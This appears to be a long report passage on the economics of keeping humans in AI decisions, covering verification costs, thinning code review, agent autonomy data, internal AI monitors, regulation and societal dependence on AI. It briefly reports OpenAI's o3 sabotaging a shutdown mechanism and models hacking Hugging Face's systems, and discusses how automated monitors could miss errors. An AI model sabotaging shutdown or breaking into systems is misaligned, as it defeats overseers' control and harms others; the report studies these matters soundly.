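The waiting time, t, before an outcome is known ranges from milliseconds for a computer program that won't compile to years for an investment in a start-up. Catalini and colleagues count the wait as a cost because the verifier remains responsible throughout. Experience shortens the effective wait, since an expert can often foresee the outcome, but experienced people are expensive. For example, if pay rises with experience to the power of 1.5, someone with twice the experience earns 2.8 times as much and costs 41% more per task verified.

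Computing power can grow as fast as companies build data centers, while people gain experience slowly. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect the cost of automating work to fall much faster than the cost of verifying it. They add that automating junior work may leave fewer experts to verify work later.

In the paper's model, a firm automates a task if AI costs less than the human wage. It verifies the result if a check costs less than the most it is willing to pay for one, which is its verification budget. These two thresholds divide tasks into four zones. The first two examples in the table come from the paper, and the others are illustrations added for this report.

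| Zone | Is AI cheaper than a person? | Is checking affordable? | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Writing a short piece of code |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Writing a huge program that someone would have to check line by line |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Repairing a leaking roof |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Settling a feud between business partners |

Catalini and colleagues measure the danger by a "measurability gap", the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that humans can afford to check. If AI can do 70% of tasks and humans can check 50%, the gap is 20 points. However, AI may be unable to do some of the tasks that humans can check. If only 30% of all tasks are in the safe industrial zone, where AI can do them and humans can check them, then 40% are in the runaway risk zone, where AI can do them but humans can't check them. That is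 twice the gap. They acknowledge this difference but still use the gap as their main gauge.

The insurer's verification budget, the right-hand side of the earlier rule, is $20 per decision if the insurer bears the whole loss and $8 if it bears 40%. Since review costs $11, cutting its liability to 40% moves the same claims from the safe industrial zone to the runaway risk zone, even though the software hasn't changed. Lawmakers, like engineers, can therefore move the boundary of the runaway risk zone.

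Catalini and colleagues reach the same conclusion when they calculate how much spending on verification maximizes a firm's profit. This amount rises with the firm's liability and the number of AI agents it uses, and falls as the agents become better aligned. As liability approaches zero, the firm spends as little on verification as is feasible, keeping the savings from automation while others bear most of the risk.

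They give two further reasons why firms verify too little. First, when one firm develops better checking tools or learns how a system fails, its rivals benefit too, so each firm has an incentive to let others do the work. For example, if the cost of verification rises with the square of the effort and each unit of effort brings the same benefit, a firm that counts only 40% of the benefit to society will make 40% of the ideal effort. Second, buyers may be unable to tell checked work from unchecked work. Sellers who check their work then can't charge enough to cover their costs, and cheaper, unchecked work drives them out of the market.

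### Testing the model

Catalini and colleagues use their model to explain clearly how a gap between doing and checking could arise, but they do not estimate their cost curves from data. Their prediction that the gap will widen depends on verification staying slow and expensive. They point out that some results, such as a mathematical proof or the shape of a protein, are easy to check even if nobody understands how the AI found them. Better monitoring tools and simulated practice for experts could also make checking cheaper. Verification costs might fall quickly if AI developers learn to deliver more work in a form that is easy to check.

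The treatment of waiting time also overstates how unusual AI is, since a board may wait years to learn whether a human chief executive's strategy worked. Companies cope by linking pay to results and dismissing people who fail. The case for treating AI differently needs another reason, such as the risk that thousands of copies make the same mistake at once, or the fact that software has no career to lose.

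Another problem is that the model counts only verified AI work as productive. With 100 units of AI work, 60% of it verified and alignment at 95%, the equations give 60 units of useful work and 2 units of harmful work. The remaining 38 units, which are well aligned but unchecked, contribute nothing. In reality much of this work would be useful, so firms would be even more tempted to drop review than the model implies, and doing so would be less harmful on average.

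Some failures also have little to do with externalities. Catalini and colleagues cite Zillow Offers, a home-buying business that collapsed in 2021 after its pricing algorithm systematically overvalued houses. Zillow carried that risk on its own balance sheet, so it already had a strong reason to avoid it. Misjudgment explains the collapse better than a lack of liability does, and stricter liability does less to prevent errors a firm doesn't foresee.

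Catalini and colleagues are especially doubtful about using AI to check AI. Firms will be tempted to do so because computing is cheap, but if both systems have the same design, the checker is likely to miss the first system's errors. The model represents this with a penalty that makes AI systems drift from human intentions much faster when other AI systems verify them. The researchers assume that the penalty is large but do not measure how often the errors of real systems coincide.

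Suppose the insurer bears the whole loss and adds an AI checker that costs a few cents and catches 80% of the errors a human reviewer would have caught. The remaining errors cost $4 per decision, so paying $11 for human review no longer makes sense, and society is better off without it. But if the checker shares the first system's blind spots and catches only 30%, the remaining errors cost $14 and human review is still worthwhile. An insurer that believes the 80% figure will drop human review anyway. To find out which figure is right, the insurer must keep people checking at least a sample of decisions.

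### Why firms might keep people

Liability gives firms a direct reason to keep reviewers, and insurance can strengthen that reason. If an insurer charges a firm $20 more per decision when nobody reviews the AI's work, the firm will pay $11 for a review. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the review takes place. If it can't, the premium is the same either way, and the firm saves money by dropping the reviewer.

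Catalini and colleagues expect a market for such guarantees to develop. AI companies would sell results instead of software and promise to pay if something goes wrong. The firms with the most capital and the best records of past failures could guarantee the most work, and they would hire experts to limit their losses. But the best experts might gather in a few large firms, leaving everyone else with unchecked automation.

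A firm's liability is also limited in practice by what it owns. A firm with $50 million in assets that causes the $240 million loss described earlier can cover at most 21% of the damage. The incentive to be careful is therefore weakest for small firms and for the largest disasters, unless the law makes firms carry insurance.

Customers may also pay extra for human involvement. The insurer that bears 40% of the loss would keep its reviewer if customers paid just over $3 more per decision for human approval. Catalini and colleagues expect sellers to charge more for labels such as "human-approved" if they can prove them. They also expect live theater and handmade goods to become more valuable because machines can't mass-produce them. This demand protects jobs in which customers value the person, but offers less protection for decisions they never see, such as how a supermarket orders its bread.

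The simple rule also leaves out that people may improve decisions as well as catch errors. Catalini and colleagues discuss a model by Agrawal and colleagues (2025) in which AI replaces the effort of carrying out a task but makes human judgment about where to look for improvements more valuable. In this model, full automation becomes less likely as AI tools improve, because people can adapt their judgment to new situations more flexibly than machines can.

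Catalini and colleagues reply that AI systems will acquire this kind of judgment as companies record what their experts decide. They also argue that someone who can judge one agent's work well may not have time to judge a hundred agents working at once. The second argument is more convincing because it holds even if human judgment stays better than AI's. But it supports choosing carefully which decisions people review, which firms could do without removing people altogether.

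### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the fullest case that people will stay in control. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, with people and organizations remaining in charge. Market forces would be the main reason, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They expect companies to let a system make important decisions only after it has performed reliably on less important ones. They also predict that more and more human jobs will consist of controlling AI, much as factory work has shifted from manual labor towards supervising machines.

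They do not expect people to approve every decision, and concede that requiring this would destroy much of the benefit of automation, so reviewers would approve decisions without checking them or less careful competitors would win. They argue that firms can use many other forms of control. Auditors can test a system before and during its use, and monitors can call in a person when it behaves oddly. Circuit breakers can halt it automatically when it crosses a safety limit. Designers can also restrict what the system can access and make its actions reversible.

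Selective review could remove most of the conflict between profit and safety, provided software flags the right decisions for humans to check. Suppose the health insurer's software can flag the 10% of claims that contain 80% of the preventable errors. Averaged over all claims, reviewing only those costs $1.10 per decision and prevents $16 of losses. An insurer that bears only 40% of the losses still saves $6.40, which is more than the reviews cost, so it keeps them. Reviewing all the other claims would cost $9.90 and prevent only $4 of losses, so society gains nothing from it. Selective review will do worse with new kinds of error, which may turn up in claims that the software classifies as routine.

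Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars to argue that safety and commercial success go together. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its license and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety partly explains these outcomes. This is plausible, but a handful of companies is a small sample, and the outcomes were not due to market forces alone, since regulators could take away a company's license.

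A car crash is also unusually easy to trace to the company responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves contrast this with social media, where researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms cause. TikTok's success pressured its competitors to rely more heavily on such algorithms, and the market did little to make them safer. A company therefore bears much of the loss from a crash but very little from a harmful feed.

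The essay also acknowledges that companies have very often raced to cut corners on safety, for example in mining, meatpacking and the steamboat industry. They did so because they could leave others to pay for accidents, and they stopped when regulation made the companies pay. The essay's optimism about firms therefore depends on governments more than its emphasis on market forces suggests. The essay also excludes military AI, where the pressure to act quickly may be strongest.

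The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, argues in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the most aggressive users of AI determine how fast it spreads, and that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most conservative ones. To show why medicine adopts AI slowly, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a sepsis-prediction tool that missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The AI Futures Project replies that many doctors already ask chatbots for advice without waiting for their hospitals to approve it.

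An employee's incentive to use AI can differ from the firm's. Someone who secretly lets AI write a report saves hours of work, while the employer and its customers bear most of the loss if the report is wrong. But a doctor who asks a chatbot whether she has overlooked something still makes the decision herself, so rapid adoption alone doesn't show that humans are being removed from decisions. Firms that automate aggressively don't always win, as Cruise and Uber found. They are most likely to set the pace for other firms where customers reward speed and can't easily see the errors.

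An AI system might interfere with its circuit breakers. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs while working on math problems. When the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still did so in 7 of 100 runs. A firm can reduce this risk by putting the off switch where the system can't reach it, but it has to plan and pay for that.

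It is also unclear what staying in control would mean if AI gave better advice than people could. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives being able to leave most or all of a company's big decisions to AI. Such an executive would still have the authority to overrule the AI, but if its advice were usually better than her own judgment, overruling it would usually cost the company money, and she would have little reason to do anything except approve. The company's ability to switch the system off would then depend on whether anyone there knew how to run the business without AI.

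## Where humans are being removed from decisions, and where they are kept

Trading firms took people out of individual decisions to gain speed well before the current wave of AI. A bundle of shares in 500 large American companies trades both as a futures contract in Chicago and as a fund in New York. When the Chicago price jumps, the New York price follows a moment later, and whoever trades first makes an almost certain profit. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, found that these opportunities typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. A person needs about 200 milliseconds to react to a signal, so a trader who insisted on approving each order would always be too late.

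*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) studied races to trade using London Stock Exchange records that include failed attempts, and so show the losers of each race as well as the winner. Shares in each of the largest companies had about one race a minute, most often lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average race was worth only about half the smallest possible price step, but races accounted for about 20% of trading volume. The researchers extrapolated from this one exchange to estimate that races are worth about $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets. In terms of the earlier rule for dropping review, the cost of delay is nearly the whole value of the decision.

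### The crash of 6 May 2010

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the two US market regulators, describes how a mutual fund company set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Other firms' programs began trading contracts rapidly back and forth, which raised the volume, so the selling program sped up even though few new buyers had arrived. At its lowest point that afternoon, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%.

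An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange then halted trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Over 20,000 trades in individual securities had gone through at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier, some at a cent a share. The exchanges later canceled these trades.

US exchanges soon introduced automatic halts for individual stocks. At first, trading in a stock stopped for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. A later system also blocks trades outside a band around the recent price. The halts give people time to look at what is happening, but the rules did not bring back human approval of trades.

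Markets had two advantages that most industries lack. Every competitor has to trade through an exchange, so a single rule applies to all of them and none loses customers by obeying it. The exchanges could also cancel the worst trades, whereas a hospital can't undo an operation.

### Code review under pressure

The most detailed recent measurements come from software, where companies record who wrote each change and who checked it. A developer usually submits changes to a program as a pull request, a set of edits that a colleague reads before they go into the product. This colleague has the same role as the reviewer at the health insurer.

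In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company set its engineers a twelve-month goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Because the developers started using AI at different times, the researchers could compare the change in each person's monthly output after starting with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months.

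The average active developer at one company submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI's estimated contribution was smaller, about a 1.5-fold increase, because other things at the company also changed. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer first used AI, then kept growing with use.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The table's rough counts come from applying the study's percentages to this growth, starting from 100 pull requests.

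| Pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by AI | 19 | About 260 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | About 210 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | About 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | About 100 |

People at this company did more reviews than before, but the number of changes that no person looked at rose about ninefold. The human reviews also became less detailed. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while her silent approvals roughly doubled. Most of the additional silent approvals probably did not follow a careful reading, though some may have.

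AI also made each human review slower. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those the company had labeled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval. Late in the study, the company began to let some changes through with only automated approval. The company's target may have encouraged this, because it counted only merged pull requests, and slow reviews held that number down.

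Dropping review seems to have done the company little harm so far. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. By the earlier rule, dropping review may have been the right choice for changes where a reviewer rarely caught anything important. But these measures would miss security holes, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain, and He and colleagues claim only that quality did not suddenly drop. They also consider the productivity gain an upper bound for the industry, because the company did not limit its spending on AI tools and had many new projects, where AI helped most.

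Review is also thin in open-source software. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person together with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got these pull requests approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. Human-only work showed the opposite pattern. According to the research surveyed in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), many AI-generated pull requests get no review, and people who do take part often steer the AI agent instead of checking its code independently.

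The same survey cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no such increase. The two studies covered different projects and defined AI-written code differently, so the extra work that AI code creates for reviewers probably varies considerably across projects.

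### More code than products

If human work is the bottleneck, much of the additional code should never reach users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang tested this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not, and compared changes in their output. Autocomplete raised the number of saved code changes by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with agents that work on their own.

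Demirer and colleagues found that the gain shrank at each step towards a finished product. Code changes increased by 180%, but projects increased by 50% and releases by only 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use did not increase.

They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the economy as a whole. An illustration with the earlier weak-link formula shows how tight this limit is. Suppose that coding and human work are equally important at the start, and that AI raises coding to 2.8 times its old level. Output then rises to

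Y = ((2.8⁻³ + 1)/2)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.24

times its old level, a gain of 24%. Unlimited coding would bring only 26%. Nearly all the benefit of better coding tools would already be in hand, and a company that wanted more would have to speed up the human part or take people out of it.

Weak links therefore both weaken and strengthen the incentive to remove humans. People at the bottleneck become more valuable, which helps them keep their jobs, but each hour that work spends waiting for them also costs more. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

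The releases figure does not show how much of the bottleneck is approval, because people also decide what to build, test it with customers and sell it. The flat use of apps suggests that users' limited time is another constraint, which changes to code review would not remove.

### How much freedom users give their agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how closely people supervise the company's own products. It covers 998,481 tool calls by customers' AI agents, which are systems that can act through tools, for example by running code or sending a message. Each such action is a tool call. The paper also covers sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic reported all the figures itself and used its own model, Claude, to do the classifying.

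New users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is one continuous stretch of work by the agent). Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong.

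It is plausible that users are moving from reviewing decisions to keeping the power to stop them. But an agent that never pauses for approval also gives its user more to interrupt, so the higher interruption rate doesn't prove closer attention. The comparison may also partly reflect who the users are. It covers only people who signed up after mid-September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was an unusually heavy user. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so some people may have taken a while to change the setting.

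The longest stretches of work grew quickly. One turn in a thousand lasted more than 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across model releases. Anthropic concludes that its models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. If so, the removal of humans is being held back by trust and habit as well as by the limits of the technology, and trust and habit can change without any new invention.

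Across the customers' agents, 73% of tool calls appeared to have some form of human involvement, and only 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls in the sample, appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of calls on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step gets less practical as the number of steps grows, so people supervised less closely the work that is harder to check. But Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

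These figures could understate human control, because a customer may check an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. They also provide little evidence about the economy outside software, because software accounted for nearly half of all tool calls and no other field for more than a few percent.

### Research inside AI companies

AI developers have an unusually strong incentive to automate, since faster research helps them keep up with rivals. Their mistakes also matter most for the scenarios behind the 2021 claim. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which Epoch AI developed and which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from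 a general instruction while a person supervises.

By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none had reached AL5. Anthropic derived the figures from internal messages and documents. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries its own risks.

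According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August. A second system looked for problems afterwards and flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work a week for further automated review. About 50 of those records a week went to a person.

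Business Today reports that one to two records in a thousand are flagged. By these numbers, the system sends a person roughly one record in every one to two million. Anthropic's staff also see agents' work in other ways, for example when they supervise a task or review code. Still, this review is far more selective than that of the insurer that checked 10% of its claims, and its value depends almost entirely on whether the automatic systems pick the right 50.

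In the same month, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reported in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. By mid-August, its agents put in 3.1 working days for every eight hours of human labor but rarely did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes over six months had needed at least one human intervention, according to Irtafax's Ukrainian-language article *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*, so removing people at that point would have meant losing many of those successes.

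AI agents' need for human help seems to be falling quickly. OpenAI's update of 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports that agents complete 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that this share was 13% in March, and that for two-to-four-hour tasks it rose from 23% to 46% by October. Agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI cautions that part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate.

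OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep access to its agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com. These answers may overstate the agents' value, because the question was hypothetical and the respondents help build the product. They also concern the value of AI as labor, not the value of letting it act without approval.

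Spending is stronger evidence than statements. Infobae reports that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September. Two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at peak times. Someone supervising four agents can't follow each as closely as they could follow a single agent, whatever the company's oversight policy.

### When a human reviewer adds little

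Keeping a person in a decision doesn't always improve it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with the usual reference material, either alone or alongside GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

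The doctors had access to better answers than their own and often failed to use them. This is only weak evidence for removing doctors, though a hospital that looked only at these numbers might conclude that they add cost without benefit. Somebody had already examined the patients and written up the relevant facts, which is a large part of a doctor's work, and the researchers had designed GPT-4's instructions with care. Training doctors to use the system better might also close the gap. The result is stronger evidence that simply giving a person access to an AI system is a poor way to combine the two.

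### Legal duties to keep a person involved

The law can require companies to keep people involved in decisions even when removing them might be more profitable. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. The design must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

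This requires that people be able to stop and overrule a system, but for most systems they need not approve each decision. A bank could still let software decide routine loans. The duty was to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. Until then, companies that do not expect to pay for their errors have little other reason to build in these controls.

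In September 2026, California adopted a law that prohibits employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone. Such a law stops an employer from removing humans from these decisions completely, and it applies equally to local competitors. It may still give workers little protection, because a manager who confirms fifty dismissals in an afternoon may satisfy a requirement for human involvement without checking any of them, like the reviewers who approved code without a comment. A regulator can easily count approvals, but to tell whether the review is real, it would need to know how often managers disagree with the software and whether they were right.

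### Pauses after incidents

In 2026, two of the leading AI developers voluntarily paused some training, which they would not have done if competition had left them no choice. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after it found that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The pause affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and Help Net Security reports that OpenAI used the time to strengthen security, testing and monitoring. Anthropic says it also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

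Both companies therefore accepted some delay in a close race. They also accepted an ongoing need for extra computing power, since the monitoring that OpenAI describes can use about 20% as much as the work it checks, according to Irtafax. This counts against the strongest version of the competition argument, in which any company that slows down for safety will fail.

The two pauses are weaker evidence that companies would stop before an incident, or stop for long. Both came after AI systems had broken into other organizations' computers, when continuing as before risked lawsuits, new regulation and further break-ins. The companies also faced similar public pressure at about the same time, so a rival was less likely to use the pause to pull ahead. Neither company has published what the delay cost it, so the size of the loss either would tolerate is unknown.

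According to The Next Web, Anthropic holds that a pause by a single laboratory would only change who leads, and has proposed a system for several laboratories in several countries to slow down together. The same reasoning applies in the example of the two insurers, where only a rule that bound both could save the reviewers. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang, argued instead that AI companies would pace themselves safely, and that President Trump rejected the idea of new rules.

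The pauses also did not return decisions to people. They stopped certain kinds of training until the safeguards, which were largely automatic, were better. In the following months, OpenAI's researchers handed more work to agents. In October, agents did 5.7 working days of work per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May.

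## What it means for a society to depend on AI

OpenAI's researchers would get much less done without their agents, but they could still do research, as they did before the agents were much help. Heavy use alone is therefore not dependence, which requires that doing without AI would bring unacceptable loss. The size of that loss depends on how soon something else can take over and how well it does the job. If AI is off for N days, a rough measure of the loss is

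a × T + b × (N − T),

where T is the number of days until a fallback is working, a is the loss per day until then, and b is the loss per day afterwards. A fallback is the people, skills and equipment that could do the work without AI.

Suppose a supermarket chain loses $2 million a day when its ordering software fails. Its store managers regularly practice ordering by phone, so they can take over after two days, which cuts the loss to $100,000 a day. A 30-day failure would cost this chain $6.8 million. A second chain uses the same software but has nobody who can order by phone, so the same failure would cost it $60 million. The software is equally useful to both chains on a normal day, but the second depends on it far more.

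Giving up AI for good is harder than surviving an outage. If even the first chain went ten years without the software, it would lose $4 million in the first two days and then spend about $365 million more on ordering. A fallback that gets a society through a collapse of its AI systems may therefore be too expensive to sustain if people have to keep misaligned systems switched off.

Which losses are "unacceptable" is a value judgment that depends on the danger. People would accept enormous losses to stop AI systems that were clearly about to kill them, but only very small losses to stop systems that might be making public life slightly worse. Dependence therefore matters most when the evidence of danger is ambiguous, because people would have to accept obvious losses from a shutdown without being sure what harm it would prevent.

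### Use, trust and formal authority

A society depends on an AI system to the extent that losing it would cause harm. The number of people who use a system is a poor guide to this. If every chatbot that writes birthday greetings stopped tonight, millions of people would notice but hardly anyone would suffer, while a little-known program that kept a country's payments running could be indispensable. Trust is also a poor guide. People can trust a tool they could easily do without, and a patient may distrust the only hospital in town but still depend on it.

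A society can give AI formal authority without becoming dependent on it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people who delegate decisions may keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. For example, a city could let software control all its traffic lights and still be able to go back to fixed timers within an hour. Conversely, a company may be unable to run without an AI system that its chief executive has the legal right to overrule.

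Sienicki and Sienicki reserve the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases where people have lost both their influence over the future and any realistic way to restore it. This is a much stronger condition than dependence, because a dependent society may still be able to rebuild its fallback, though with great difficulty.

### Three questions for hard cases

One test of dependence is to ask what would stop if someone turned the AI systems off, how long it would take to replace them, and whether anyone still has the skill, equipment and authority to do so. The table gives rough answers for four imagined cases.

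| Case | What stops? | How long does a replacement take? | Who could make the switch? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A navigation app | Very little, though some trips take longer | Minutes, using road signs or another app | Almost any driver |
| A power grid that AI keeps in balance | Possibly the electricity supply and most other work | Hours if engineers can run the grid by hand, perhaps years if they can't | Engineers who still practice and have manual controls |
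| A hospital whose staff have lost practice | Few services, but the staff make more mistakes | Weeks to years, depending on the skill | The staff have the equipment and authority but not enough skill |
| A market that only machines can follow | Trading at its present speed | Minutes to halt trading, longer to organize a slower market | The exchange or its regulator, but no single trader |

A society can lose a skill without becoming dependent on the technology that replaced it. Many drivers might struggle to find their way with a paper map, but a wrong turn usually delays them by only a few minutes. An ambulance service in a large city would be more dependent, because the same delay could kill a patient.

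Modern societies can't do without electricity, but they depend on AI for it only if nobody can run the power grid any other way. Two countries could have the same grid and the same software, yet only one might depend on AI because it no longer trains its engineers to run the grid by hand.

No trading firm can go back to human traders on its own, but the exchange could slow all firms down at once. Society depends on the trading machines only if a slower market would be much worse at raising money and setting prices, and making trades a few milliseconds faster probably helps little with either.

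Switching away from AI requires skill, equipment and authority, so the delay depends on whichever takes longest to restore. For example, a hospital might have capable doctors and working instruments but be unable to use them if insurers refused to pay for examinations without AI.

### One supplier or AI as such

A company that can't work without one supplier's AI may be able to switch to a rival's. A society depends on AI in general if every acceptable replacement for its AI systems is also AI. Switching suppliers won't reliably fix misalignment if developers have trained all the leading systems in similar ways, because a rival's system may have the same fault. Products that look independent may also run on the same underlying model or in the same data centers.

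Moving to a rival also takes preparation, as an outage at the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS) showed in October 2025. It hit the largest AWS region, and thousands of sites and apps failed or slowed down, including Amazon.com, Signal and Snapchat, according to the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer. The news article *A single point of failure triggered the Amazon outage affecting millions* reports that the outage lasted 15 hours and 32 minutes. A service that tracks outages received over 17 million reports of problems at 3,500 organizations.

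A bug in software that manages the internet addresses of a single database service caused the failure, which then spread to AWS's rented servers and the system that distributes traffic among them. A customer with up-to-date copies of its data and programs at another cloud company could have moved there, but few companies can make such copies within 15 hours of a failure.

Some customers had written procedures for switching over by hand, but Akamai, which sells competing services, reports that these relied on AWS interfaces that were also down. Keeping systems in several data centers within the region didn't help either. A version of the database that spans several regions was almost unaffected, according to Chiang in *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia*.

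Lost expertise may also have prolonged the outage. The Pragmatic Engineer cites a claim by The Register, a technology news site, that AWS badly missed staff who knew its systems thoroughly but had quit. The length of the outage is consistent with this claim but does not prove it, since a failure that spreads through several systems can take even the best engineers a long time to repair.

This was a failure of cloud computing, not of AI, and most of the affected companies could wait a day, so it is weak evidence of how well a society would cope without AI for months. It is evidence that dependence on a shared supplier can go unnoticed until the supplier fails, and that a fallback is unreliable if it shares a part with the system it backs up.

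### Lost skills

People may lose skills that they stop practicing, or pay less attention when they expect a machine to catch what they miss. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced AI for spotting growths in late 2021. From then on, the centers used the AI on some days and not on others.

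The researchers compared 795 examinations from roughly three months before the introduction of AI with 648 from the three months after it. None of these examinations used AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower.

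But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, and the centers used the free capacity to see patients from their waiting lists, so the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Detection fell most at the two centers that had started with the highest rates, which could partly be chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

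Another figure from the study makes the result harder to interpret. On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had achieved earlier without it. The gap could be due to chance. Patients in the second period may also have had fewer adenomas to find, which would explain part of the apparent loss of skill. Or the doctors may have become less attentive even when the AI was on.

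The comparison between days with and without AI is also more relevant to dependence. Taken at face value, it implies that switching the AI off for good would have reduced detection from 25.3% to 22.4%, so doctors would have missed adenomas in another 29 patients per thousand. This would be a serious harm, but the centers could have kept working.

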